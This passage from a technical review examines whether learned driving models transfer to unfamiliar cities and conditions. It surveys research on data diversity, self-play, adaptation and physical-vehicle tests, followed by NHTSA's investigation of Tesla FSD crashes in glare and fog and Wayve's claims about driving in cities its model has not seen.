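One remedy is to train on more places from the start. In the simulator experiments, varied recordings helped more than additional recordings of the same town. Jaiswal (2026) argues in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* that this also holds for real cities. The study uses nuPlan recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas, and Argoverse 2 recordings from Miami and Austin. The test set consists of 24,988 Argoverse 2 scenarios left out of training.

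Jaiswal's model predicts how traffic will develop but does not drive. Its input is the tracks of the recording car and its 20 nearest neighbours, without camera images. From the first 30 time steps, it predicts an internal summary of the next 20. The squared error of this prediction is the "surprise score", and a low score means the traffic developed as predicted.

| Training data | Scenarios | Surprise score |
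|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 0.228 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 0.236 |

In the equal-size comparison, mixing the two datasets lowered the score by 16.5%, averaged over three training runs. But the mixture included training data from Argoverse 2, the dataset used for the test. If Jaiswal drew the 63,000 scenarios evenly from the whole pool, about 48,000 came from Argoverse 2. The result may therefore show the benefit of having trained on data from the test cities. The nuPlan set, which the paper counts as one geography, also covers several cities on two continents.

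The comparison with 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios avoids the first problem, since both models had training data from the test dataset. The mixture still scored better with less than a third as much data, but the larger figure comes from a single run in which training became unstable. The scores also may not be fully comparable, because each model predicts its own internal summary, and a simpler summary is easier to predict. The study supports collecting varied data, but it doesn't show that a car would drive better in a new city.

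Generated images could supply variety more cheaply. The benchmark in *CityGen* (2026) pretrains models on synthetic images, fine-tunes them on real recordings from Singapore and tests them in Boston. It also includes a model trained on both cities, which helps separate the effect of an unfamiliar city from that of a difficult one.

### Policies that lose almost nothing

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, report driving policies that lose practically no performance in new cities. They trained the policies without recordings of human driving, using self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a policy practises among copies of itself. The simulator filled streets from real maps with random traffic, cones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians, and varied the size and handling of the vehicles.

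The researchers trained five policies on different maps: Waymo's, all four nuPlan cities, the US cities in nuPlan, Las Vegas alone, and five artificial CARLA towns. They tested each policy on Waymo's maps and in each nuPlan city. The policies' average safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.722 to 0.740. Their scores for realism, or how closely simulated driving resembles human driving, ranged from 0.720 to 0.731. The policy trained on the CARLA towns scored lowest on both measures, but only 0.018 and 0.011 below the best. Safety scores were lowest in Las Vegas, and training there gave no advantage in that city.

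Even the change to left-hand traffic made no visible difference. The policy trained only in US cities had a realism score of 0.747 in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for the policy whose training maps included Singapore. A separate policy was trained for longer, with many randomly generated scenes of unusual situations such as roadworks and accident sites. It scored 70.87 out of 100 on 80 situations of these kinds, while the best earlier planner scored 63.66. A policy can evidently learn to handle a blocked lane without training on the street where it later encounters one.

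This is strong evidence against the idea that driving decisions always need local experience. It applies to a policy that receives the exact positions of other road users and a detailed lane map. The map shows which way each lane runs, so the policy doesn't have to work out from camera images that Singapore drives on the left. Each policy was tested on only about 100 scenarios per city, so a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. The safety score also doesn't measure progress, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

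Developers can try to pass such skills on to a camera-based model. *DriveZero* (2026) does this in the same two stages as Xiong and colleagues' system, but the camera-based model still has to recognise unfamiliar roads and signs in its images. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, interpret the company Wayve's tour of 500 cities as evidence that large models can transfer directly to cities similar enough to their training data. They think Wayve's approach needs local recordings for cities with distinctly different traffic.

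### Adapting the model before launch

The usual way to adapt a model is to record human driving in the new city and fine-tune on it, but a small sample may help little. When Yasarla and colleagues fine-tuned the Boston-trained SparseDrive on a random 5% of the Singapore training data, its path error fell only from 0.90 to 0.89 metres, and its collision rate rose slightly.

RoCA makes better use of such a sample. It learns a collection of typical driving situations, each paired with a path that a human drove. A statistical method called a Gaussian process compares a new scene with this collection, predicts a path and estimates its uncertainty. Developers can then obtain human paths for the most uncertain scenes first. With 5% of the Singapore data chosen in this way, RoCA reduced the path error to 0.67 metres and the collision rate from 0.17% to 0.14%. If no human paths are available, developers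 can train on the predicted paths instead. Slides for the conference version, *RoCA* (2026), also report that RoCA raised the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive from 77.74 to 80.38.

Wang and colleagues' method, NOMAD, needs no human driving from the new city. It requires a lane-level map, including the direction of traffic, and rough information such as speed limits and traffic density. Like Wu and colleagues' policies, it works with the positions of nearby vehicles and the layout of the road instead of camera images. For the move from Boston to Singapore, it works as follows:

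1. Behavioural cloning on 3,200 short recordings from Boston produces a starting policy.
2. A program places vehicles and destinations on sections of the Singapore map, which gives 25,600 practice scenarios.
3. Copies of the policy drive all the vehicles. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. Training adjusts the policy to earn more points, with a penalty for moving away from the behaviour learned in Boston.
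5. The developer chooses among versions saved during training, some of which reach the destination more often while others drive more like humans.

The quantity that training maximises in step 4 is

expected reward − 0.08 × KL(Boston policy, new policy),

where KL measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of the Boston policy in the same situations. Without this penalty and the Boston starting policy, vehicles still learned to reach their destinations, but their movements were less human-like.

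Each test in Singapore lasted nine seconds, and a vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination in that time.

| Policy | Success rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston policy, direct transfer | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Behavioural cloning on Singapore recordings | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human drives, in the policy's limited set of moves | 88.3% | 0.806 |

From Boston to Singapore, NOMAD more than doubled the success rate of direct transfer. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of drives, and collision failures from 3.9% to 0.7%. From Singapore to Boston, the total failure rate fell from 63.3% to 13.6%. In one Boston scene under direct transfer, a vehicle kept to the left, as it had learned in Singapore, and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. After adaptation, all the vehicles in that scene kept right and arrived.

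The policy trained on Singapore recordings is a weak baseline because it learned from only eight hours of driving, split into 3,200 nine-second scenarios. More importantly, the tested policy controlled all the moving vehicles, so the results don't show how it would cope with Singapore's human drivers. Wang and colleagues also point out that incomplete maps can leave kerbside parking and access areas out of the practice scenarios. Roadworks that begin after the map was made would be missing too.

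NOMAD's results seem to conflict with TerraZero's. When Wang and colleagues ran NOMAD's self-play in Boston instead of Singapore, the policy improved much less in Singapore, and they concluded that most of what it learned was specific to the city. In TerraZero, Wu and colleagues found that the training city hardly mattered. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues varied the vehicles and traffic far more and did not tie their policies to one city's human drivers. The papers also use different scores. In about a third of the Boston policy's failures in Singapore, the vehicle ran out of time without leaving the road or hitting anything, and a safety score that ignores progress would miss these failures.

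### Adapting while driving

Fang and colleagues' test-time adaptation changes the model during the drive, without labelled data from the new city. It adjusts only the scale and shift values in certain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a suitable range. In SparseDrive, these are 7,680 of 86 million weights. For each new frame, the method carries out these steps:

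1. It measures how undecided the model is about the objects it detects. If q is the model's confidence in a detection, the measure is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.
2. It takes the plan made from the previous frame and measures the squared distance between the position planned for this moment and the car's actual position.
3. It adds the two measures and changes the selected weights slightly to reduce the sum.
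4. It keeps each changed weight within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values.
5. It recalculates the position error from step 2 with the new weights. If the error has fallen, it keeps them, and otherwise it restores the old ones. The model then plans the next path.

For SparseDrive, an update takes about 18 milliseconds. In the three Singapore districts, adaptation reversed 10% to 36% of the increase in path error and 8% to 45% of the increase in collision rate. In Holland Village, the path error was still twice that in Boston. The collision results are uncertain because a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point may come from a handful of planned paths.

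A larger problem is the source of the feedback in step 2. On a recording, the car is where the human driver took it, so every update contains some information about how a human has just driven in Singapore. When the model drives, the car's position depends on the model's own plans. If the car follows a bad plan exactly, the position error is zero and doesn't show that the plan was bad.

Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test on ten simulated routes, using heavy image noise rather than a new city. Adaptation raised the driving score of all five models. SimLingo successfully completed six routes instead of four, but SparseDriveV2 still completed only one and collided on eight. Where the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the one with the best adapted score, which probably makes the gains look larger.

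The check in step 5 does not measure safety directly. In a test with noisy recordings, another model, UniAD, adapted using only the position error. Its path error fell from 1.38 to 1.29 metres, but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. Adding the detection measure reduced the collision rate to 0.72%. The method also depends on accurate position data. With severe errors in position and heading, and blurred images, adaptation no longer reduced UniAD's path error.

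### What a developer has to test again

With more varied training, the model's weights stay fixed after testing, so results from cities left out of training apply to the version that later drives on the road. The test is fair only if those cities are missing from every stage of training, including the backbone's pretraining. The developer also needs several such cities, with different kinds of traffic. For example, if a model is trained in other US cities, testing it in Pittsburgh does not show whether it can handle left-hand traffic.

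Adaptation before launch creates a new model, so the old model's test results no longer apply directly. Even retraining on identical data made a large difference in the CARLA experiments. The developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests on the adapted version, among local drivers and on streets in the new city that were not used for the adaptation. If the adapted version will also replace the old one in the original city, the developer has to test it there too. With a method like NOMAD, the developer should choose one of the saved versions before the final test, because picking the version with the best test result and then reporting that result would overstate its performance.

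Adaptation while driving can change the weights after every frame, so the developer has to test the updating procedure as well as the starting model. That requires long closed-loop drives through changing conditions, including some with faulty position data. Fang and colleagues reset the weights after each short nuScenes scene, which limits how far they can drift. Their running average moves a fifth of the way towards the new weights at each update, so it can shift by up to 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 per frame, or 0.04 over a 40-frame scene. In an hour without a reset, at two frames per second, it could shift by up to 7.2. For the scale values, that is several times their usual starting value of 1 before training. A developer could instead keep the weights within a fixed distance of the tested version, although with 7,680 adjustable weights nobody could test every combination inside that limit.

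## Experiments with physical vehicles on tracks and roads

Tests on a physical car include conditions that recordings and most simulators leave out, such as delayed steering, slipping tyres and moved sensors. They also cost far more per kilometre, so academic groups tend to use small vehicles or a single stretch of road, and often count so few failures that chance could explain the differences between models.

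### A toy truck under a different sky

Codevilla and colleagues, who added turn commands to behavioural cloning, tested their network on a one-fifth-scale truck as well as in CARLA. They drove the truck by remote control through a residential area for two hours, mostly in sunshine. The network then drove a route with 14 junctions under an overcast sky. A person stepped in if the truck hit something, stayed off the road for more than five seconds or missed the same turn twice. Codevilla and colleagues do not state whether the two hours of driving included the test route, so the result is evidence only about how the network handles a change of light, not unseen roads.

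The researchers had added image augmentation and steering disturbances to ordinary behavioural cloning. During training, software randomly changed the contrast, brightness and tone of the images, blurred them, added noise or blanked out small rectangles. They disturbed the steering during some recordings so that the network could learn from the driver's corrections. The table shows the effect of leaving out each addition, for the truck and for a network trained on two hours of driving in CARLA's Town 1.

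| Training | Truck: turns missed | Truck: interventions | Truck: time | CARLA: training town | CARLA: new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0% | 0.67 | 2 min 19 s | 88% | 64% |
| No steering disturbances | 24.4% | 8.67 | 4 min 39 s | 56% | 22% |
| No image augmentation | 73% | 39 | 10 min 41 s | 80% | 0% |

The truck's figures are averages over three runs, except for the version in the last row, which the researchers ran only once to avoid breaking the truck. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a rise from less than one intervention to 39.

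In the CARLA results, removing augmentation lowered the success rate by only eight percentage points in the training town, but in the new town the network completed no routes without it. A developer who tested only in the training town could reasonably conclude that augmentation made little difference.

Codevilla and colleagues also took the truck to three places that looked very different from the training area. They report that it consistently followed the lane and obeyed commands, but give no distances or intervention counts. These trials show that such a network can work in a new place, but they don't establish how often it fails there.

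### Small cars on indoor tracks

On an indoor track, researchers can repeat a drive many times in the same conditions. *A controlled investigation of behaviorally-cloned deep neural network behaviors* (Teti, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) compared seven network designs on a small remote-controlled rover. The networks learned from about 243,000 video frames of people driving around an L-shaped foam track, roughly 3.6 by 2.3 metres, in medium light. Each network then steered the rover for 40 attempted laps of the same track, half in brighter and half in dimmer light. Most of the modern image-processing networks completed about 95% of their laps with at least one type of image input, and one of them, AlexNet, completed all 40.

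For a second test, the researchers changed the track to an oval, rearranged the room, placed unfamiliar objects on the track and used another rover of the same model. AlexNet completed 22 of 40 laps, VGG-16 completed 18 and ResNet-26 completed 10. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't separate their effects. The objects may account for much of the drop in performance, because the networks had trained on an empty track and had never had to steer around anything. With 40 attempts each, the difference between AlexNet and VGG-16 could easily be due to chance.

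ResNet-26 may have done poorly because it relied on the pink walls at the bends of the training track. Teti and colleagues altered images one pixel at a time, measured how much the network's output changed, and found that it often responded to these walls. Like the barn, the walls were a cue that worked well enough on the training track, but a track of another colour would lack it.

Yildirim, Dagda and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Cloning Models Reality Check for Autonomous Driving*, used a 39-centimetre research car on several track layouts. They trained their networks only on an elliptical layout, then tested them on new recordings from it and on recordings from a round layout. The networks predicted only steering angles, and the paper reports no scores for laps driven by them. On the ellipse, the best network was off by an average of 0.08 radians, or about 4.6 degrees, for a car whose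 wheels could turn up to 28.65 degrees either way. All the networks tested on the round track did worse there, but the paper shows this only in graphs, without error figures. It also gives no error figures for an S-shaped layout with changing edge colours that the team built.

The round track required almost constant full steering to the right, which was also the most common command in the training data the researchers examined. A network that always steered hard right, whatever the image showed, would have done well. The networks' predictions were nevertheless worse on this track, which suggests that the unfamiliar view degraded them even though the correct command was common in training.

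Yildirim and colleagues stopped using image augmentation because they found it did not help. However, they do not report a comparison of results with and without it on the unseen layouts, where the CARLA results for the truck's network suggest augmentation would matter most.

A model can also fail on its own training track if the car goes at a different speed. Tampuu and colleagues argue that the same view of a bend requires different steering at different speeds. They tested the effect of speed with one-tenth-scale cars on a 17-metre track, where a slow lap took about 24 seconds and a fast one about 15. They trained separate networks on slow and fast driving, then counted wall collisions over ten laps at each speed.

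| Network input | Trained slow, driven slow | Trained slow, driven fast | Trained fast, driven fast | Trained fast, driven slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Three successive images | 0 | 20 | 8 | 19 |

At the lower speed, the networks trained on fast driving turned too early and hit the inside wall. Open-loop tests barely revealed this problem. The three-image network trained on fast laps had an average steering error of 0.0612 on fast recordings and 0.0614 on slow ones, yet its collisions rose from 8 to 19 at the lower speed.

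A model that outputs only steering could make the same mistake on the winter bend, with its temporary speed limit. Tampuu and colleagues expect models that output a path to be less affected, because drivers take similar paths at different moderate speeds.

### Known and unseen racing circuits

In the indoor experiments, the new layouts usually came with other changes. A simulated racing car provides a more direct comparison of known and unseen tracks, although it is not a physical test. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Schwietert (2024), in *Race Car Driver Model*, trained two models on 100 expert laps, 50 on each of two circuits. One model received the positions of points along the edges of the track. The other received a bird's-eye image of the track around the car. Schwietert then tested both on 12 recorded laps of each of two new circuits. The models predicted steering,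 braking and acceleration without driving. These are their steering errors, measured as the square root of the average squared error:

| Model input | Training circuits | First new circuit | Second new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track-edge points | 0.032 | 0.098 | 0.120 |
| Bird's-eye image | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.043 |

The two models steered equally well on the known circuits. On the new ones, the edge-point model's error was three to four times as high, while the image model's rose by 9% and 34%. Similarly, two of the CARLA networks in the simulator experiments performed equally well in their training town but very differently in a new one.

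Both models probably had an easier task than a driver arriving at a new circuit, because their inputs included a description of the path ahead, calculated from the expert's lap of that circuit. The thesis therefore shows how well the models could turn a known path into steering and pedal commands, but not whether they could find a good path themselves.

Schwietert also measured how much of each new circuit was familiar to the models by comparing their inputs there with their training inputs. For the image model, about 60% of the first new circuit and 25% of the second resembled the training data. For the edge-point model, the figures were 14% and 1%. A straight on a new circuit can look much like one on an old circuit, so "new track" is only a rough description of what a model hasn't seen, and how rough it is depends on the model's input.

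On the familiar parts, both models' errors were as low as on the training circuits. On the unfamiliar parts, the thesis gives average errors over all three controls of 0.079 for the image model and 0.26 for the edge-point model. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the edge-point model's average error of only 0.129 over the whole second circuit, since 99% of that circuit counted as unfamiliar for the model. The increase in error does seem to be concentrated in unfamiliar sections, but its size there is uncertain.

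### A full-size car on Estonian rally roads

The University of Tartu's tests with a full-size car address prior exposure more directly, because the researchers trained some networks with recordings of the test road and some without. Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (*LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, 2022) recorded human driving on the routes of Rally Estonia, which are mostly narrow gravel roads with very little traffic. They used about 460 km of these recordings, made from May to October 2021, to train slightly modified versions of NVIDIA's steering network.

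Some of the networks received camera images, and others received images from a lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections. Each lidar image combined the distance to surrounding surfaces, the strength of the reflections and the amount of ambient light. The networks controlled only the steering, and the car was set to drive at 80% of a human driver's speed at each point on the route.

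In each test run, the car drove a 4.3 km section of road in both directions, about 8 km in total. A safety driver took over whenever the situation seemed too dangerous.

| Conditions | Sensor | Test road in training data? | Interventions in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, day | Camera | No | 2, 4, 7 |
| Spring, day | Camera | Yes | 3 |
| Autumn, day | Lidar | No | 2, 2, 3, 0 |
| Autumn, day | Lidar | Yes | 0 |
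| Autumn, night | Lidar | No | 8, 3 |
| Autumn, night | Lidar | Yes | 1 |
| Winter, snow | Lidar | No | 19, 22, 34 |

In daylight, the networks that had not trained on the road usually drove between 1.2 and 4.2 km per intervention. They transferred to a new road after training on only about 15 hours of recordings, but they were still far from driving safely without a human. The camera and lidar tests took place half a year apart, and the researchers warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

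The road was not completely new to the development process either. The researchers stopped training each network when its error on a separate set of recordings no longer improved, and about 60% of that set, by distance, came from the rally stage that contains the test road. The networks were not trained on those recordings, but the recordings influenced which version of each network the researchers tested.

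To measure the benefit of prior exposure, Tampuu and colleagues trained one camera network and one lidar network with an extra recording of the test road in each direction. The lidar network needed no interventions by day, and they conclude that it clearly benefited. However, one of the lidar networks without this exposure also had a run without interventions when they tested it again on another day. Over four daytime runs, the lidar networks that had not trained on the road needed seven interventions in 34 km. At that rate, about one run in six would have no interventions by chance alone. The camera network with exposure needed three interventions, which is within the range for the camera networks without it.

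The night runs are better evidence that exposure helped, with one intervention for the exposed network compared with three and eight without exposure. But the first figure comes from a single run by one network, and the other two both come from one network on the same road.

The lidar network trained with added recordings of the test road also had a lower steering error on those recordings, about 4 degrees instead of 6. Because the network had already trained on them, the improvement is little evidence that it would steer more accurately on new drives there.

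Snow had a much larger effect, cutting the distance between interventions to between 226 and 425 metres, roughly a tenth of the autumn distance. The lidar networks drove reasonably well in the forest, where trees marked the sides of the road, and failed mainly between open fields. The camera networks steered off the road immediately, both in snow and at night. A software error had swapped red and blue in their images in those tests, but the researchers expect that correct colours would have made little difference.

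Performance fell about as much after an unplanned change to the car as it did in snow. Someone had moved the lidar from the centre of the roof to the front before the spring session. The three networks that had not been trained on the road then drove only 252 to 481 metres between interventions, although the researchers had tried to compensate by adjusting the images. The network that had been trained on the road needed no interventions there in autumn, but now needed one every 604 metres. The season had also changed, so the sensor's position may not explain the whole loss.

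Moving the edge of the input image one pixel to the left or right visibly changed how the car positioned itself on the road. Teti and colleagues report that another full-size car, built by Toromanoff's team, also drove poorly at first because its network was very sensitive to camera calibration.

Recordings of a road therefore capture it only as it appears to a particular sensor in a particular position. If a company moves its cameras or installs the model in a different car, it can still truthfully say that the model has seen the road, but the old test results may no longer apply.

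### From redrawn recordings to a new road

The Tartu networks learned by copying human steering. In Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020), *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, a steering policy learned instead by trial and error in VISTA, the simulator of redrawn recordings that Mallak and Maalouf later used. The training worked as follows:

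1. The policy chooses a steering command, and the simulator calculates the car's new position.
2. The simulator estimates the distance to everything in the nearest recorded image, then redraws the image from the new position.
3. The policy earns a reward for every step it stays in its lane, and the attempt ends if it drifts more than a metre from the recorded path.
4. Training continues until the policy can drive 10 km without leaving the lane.

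The policy never receives the human driver's steering commands. It also trains in positions that a careful driver avoids, because the simulator can redraw views shifted by up to 1.5 metres to either side and turned by up to 15 degrees.

Amini and colleagues then tested the policy in a full-size Toyota Prius on more than 3 km of rural road, in an area absent from the training data. The road had no clearly defined lanes or edges, vegetation grew in its cracks, and trees cast strong shadows on it. A human set the speed at a constant 20 km/h. They report that the policy could drive on this road and that it recovered from near-crash positions about twice as often as the best imitation-learning methods they compared it with. End-to-end models trained only on CARLA's images could not drive the real car at all, so using real images was probably important.

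This is good evidence that lane keeping, a narrow skill, can transfer to a new road without any recordings from that road. It also supports the idea that recordings from varied positions on known roads can be more useful than recordings of repeated clean passes.

*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the simulator to lidar and event cameras, and policies trained in it drove a full-size car with each type of sensor. An event camera reports changes in brightness instead of complete images. Much of this change comes from the car's own movement, so a network can infer from it how the human is steering and repeat that command without using any information about the road. Such a network fails badly when it has to drive, like the model that relied on the dashboard brake light.

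To prevent this, Amini and colleagues made the simulated car move in a random direction before pairing the sensor data with the correct steering command, which came from a controller that knew the car's exact position. The network could then no longer infer the correct command from the car's movement, so it had to use the layout of the road.

### Few drives, low speeds and a human ready to steer

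Each of the two tests of full-size cars on unseen roads took place in a single small area. Repeated drives there make the result more reliable for that area but add little evidence about others. Even within the Tartu team's 4.3 km section, the results in snow depended heavily on whether the car was in the forest or between fields. The same networks would probably have needed many more interventions on a route with more open fields. It is therefore risky to describe success on one new road as a general ability to drive on unseen roads, as Amini and colleagues do in their abstract.

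The tasks were narrow as well. In the Tartu tests, the safety driver took over whenever another car approached, and the researchers did not count these interventions. They also excluded interventions at junctions, because they had trained the networks only to follow the road. Their figures therefore measure steering on a nearly empty road, not whether the car would have stopped for a pedestrian or kept a safe distance from a lorry.

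A nervous safety driver takes over sooner, which can raise the number of interventions without any change in the model. The Tartu team did not count an intervention when the network turned the wheel at the same moment and in the same direction as the safety driver. An intervention ends a mistake before anyone can know whether it would have led to a crash. The count also does not show how far the car strays from a human driver's path. The lidar network with exposure to the road needed no interventions by day, but the car spent 4.4% of the time more than a metre from that path, a larger share than with any other three-channel lidar network in the daytime tests. This may have been harmless where the road was wide, but it might not be on a narrow road with oncoming traffic.

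Low speed makes a mistake less dangerous and gives the safety driver more time to react. The Tartu team tried driving at full human speed but found it too dangerous with the weaker networks, so their results provide little evidence of how the car would perform at that speed. But driving slower than in the recordings, as they did with the full-size car, can also make a good steering model look worse than it is, as Tampuu and colleagues note in their later paper on small cars.

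The full-size cars also used small networks and little training data by current standards. Larger models with pretrained backbones might well cope better with snow or a new road. Commercial fleets test such models over far greater distances and in traffic.

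## Deployed systems: new cities, glare, fog and dust

About 3.2 million cars in the United States have Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Since 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust.

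### Nine crashes in poor visibility

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes after a Tesla with FSD switched on entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026, the regulator began a more detailed engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the totals to 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

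Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, but Tesla did not claim it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

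NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, made 24 numbered requests to Tesla. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them, including those about the individual crashes and the alerts. The investigation appears to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall.

Some of this evidence may not concern an end-to-end model. The investigation covers every version of FSD, and in the July letter NHTSA asks which version each car was running when it crashed. Tesla moved to an end-to-end network in stages from about the start of 2024, so the fatal crash, in November 2023, probably involved an older design with separate programs for detection and planning. FSD also has a separate component, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, that is supposed to recognise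 when the camera images are too poor and warn the driver.

### What exposure to fog can and cannot fix

Glare and fog test the claim that exposure is enough for safety, because no large fleet can avoid them. Tesla made this claim in a post that NHTSA quotes. The company says its fleet takes 3.5 minutes to drive half a million miles, roughly what a person might drive in 50 years, and concludes that "FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

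At that pace, the fleet drives about 206 million miles a day. If only one mile in a thousand had dense fog or a low sun straight ahead, Tesla's cars would cover about 200,000 such miles a day. But a model learns from a drive only if the company records it and selects it for training. NHTSA therefore asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla had used to train and test two versions of the component that detects poor visibility. It also asked how often each version missed poor visibility or gave a false alarm. The answers would be far better evidence than the fleet's mileage.

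More examples can improve only the parts of the system that learn. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres to stop. If glare from a low sun leaves no usable trace of a stationary car in the camera image until that car is 60 metres away, the moving car cannot stop in time, however many examples the system has trained on.

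Up to that point the problem is the sensor, because training can't teach a model to find a car that isn't in the image. Even if the model brakes the instant the car appears, the vehicle will hit it at about 28 km/h.

A good driving model could still have prevented the crash by slowing down as soon as the image washed out. At 20 metres per second, it would need only 29 metres to stop. But behavioural cloning may teach it not to slow down, because the human driver in the recordings could lower the sun visor and see the road well enough to keep going at full speed. The training data then pair washed-out images with driving at full speed, and more recordings of the same kind would reinforce this.

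The warning can fail separately, by coming too late. A driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake will travel 60 metres in that time, so the system has to warn them when the glare begins rather than when the stationary car appears.

In its letter, NHTSA asks about each of these parts, including how far away the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and hand over control. NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. A less sensitive detector raises fewer false alarms, but it may also miss more real fog. The detector also learned from examples, so it too can fail in conditions missing from its training data.

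NHTSA has narrowed the defect it alleges in Tesla's FSD since 2024. It first alleged that FSD failed to react appropriately to poor visibility, and now alleges that FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. That focus is reasonable for a system with a human supervisor. But Tesla could fix the warnings without making FSD drive any better in fog, and a driverless taxi would have no driver to warn.

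Tesla says it has tackled glare by changing its cameras and how it processes their data, which suggests that it did not expect more recordings of glare to solve the problem. In April 2025, it told investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla also says it has changed the cameras on older vehicles. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. NHTSA has asked for all material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks may show what the company knew about the limits of using cameras alone.

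### A familiar motorway with a lane blocked

The fatal crash happened in low sun on a road that had just changed. CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports, citing Arizona police, that a collision blocked the left lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock just after 5 pm on 27 November 2023 (NHTSA gives the 28th). A Toyota stopped and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people. A 71-year-old woman died.

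Few roads are more familiar to a large American fleet than an interstate. Whether or not Tesla had recordings of this stretch, almost any recording from another day would have shown an open lane with nobody standing in it. As on the winter bend, exposure to the road could not have prepared a model for what was on it that day.

The police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. FSD depends on the driver as its backup, and a backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the main system. Here the same sun may well have dazzled both the cameras and the driver. Multiplying the chance of the system failing by the chance of the driver failing, as if the two were independent, would underestimate the risk of such a crash.

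A more recent case is similar, but its cause is less certain. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a Tesla that drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, just before midnight on 13 October 2026. Police had marked the closure with cones, flares and emergency lights after an earlier fatal crash. The Tesla hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed this. If his account is correct, FSD failed to respond to the closure, and the driver monitoring also failed.

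### Wayve's claims about unfamiliar cities

Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, has made driving in unfamiliar places its main selling point. The company's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* describes Wayve's software as mapless, meaning it does not need high-definition maps, which record an area's lanes and signs in detail. Wayve's London cars do use ordinary GPS maps, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, which summarises a report by the magazine Autocar.

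To demonstrate this ability, Wayve has tested its cars around the world, in what it now calls its Global Road Trip. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities on three continents in 90 days, without retraining. In February 2026, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, put the total at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, and described this driving as "zero-shot".

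Here, zero-shot means that Wayve did not fine-tune the model for a city before driving there, but the training data could still include that city. In slides on the tour, Fabris separates cities that were completely absent from the data, such as Varese in Italy, from those with limited data supplied by partners, such as Seattle. One group made up 14% of the cities and the other 47%, so fewer than half were completely new in either case. Wayve presumably had more data for the remaining 39%. Even a place with no data can be surrounded by areas that the training data covers. Minato, one of the places without data, is part of Tokyo.

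Wayve has also published comparisons between countries. The table combines figures from EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, Autonomous Vehicle International and EVMagz, all of which repeat the company's own results.

| Country | Local training data | Result Wayve reported |
|---|---|---|
| United States | none | worse than in the UK |
| United States | 100 hours | fivefold improvement |
| United States | 500 hours, collected over eight weeks | 40-fold improvement, "approaching" UK performance |
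| Germany | none | three times better than the first US drives |
| Japan | 1% | performance doubled within a month |

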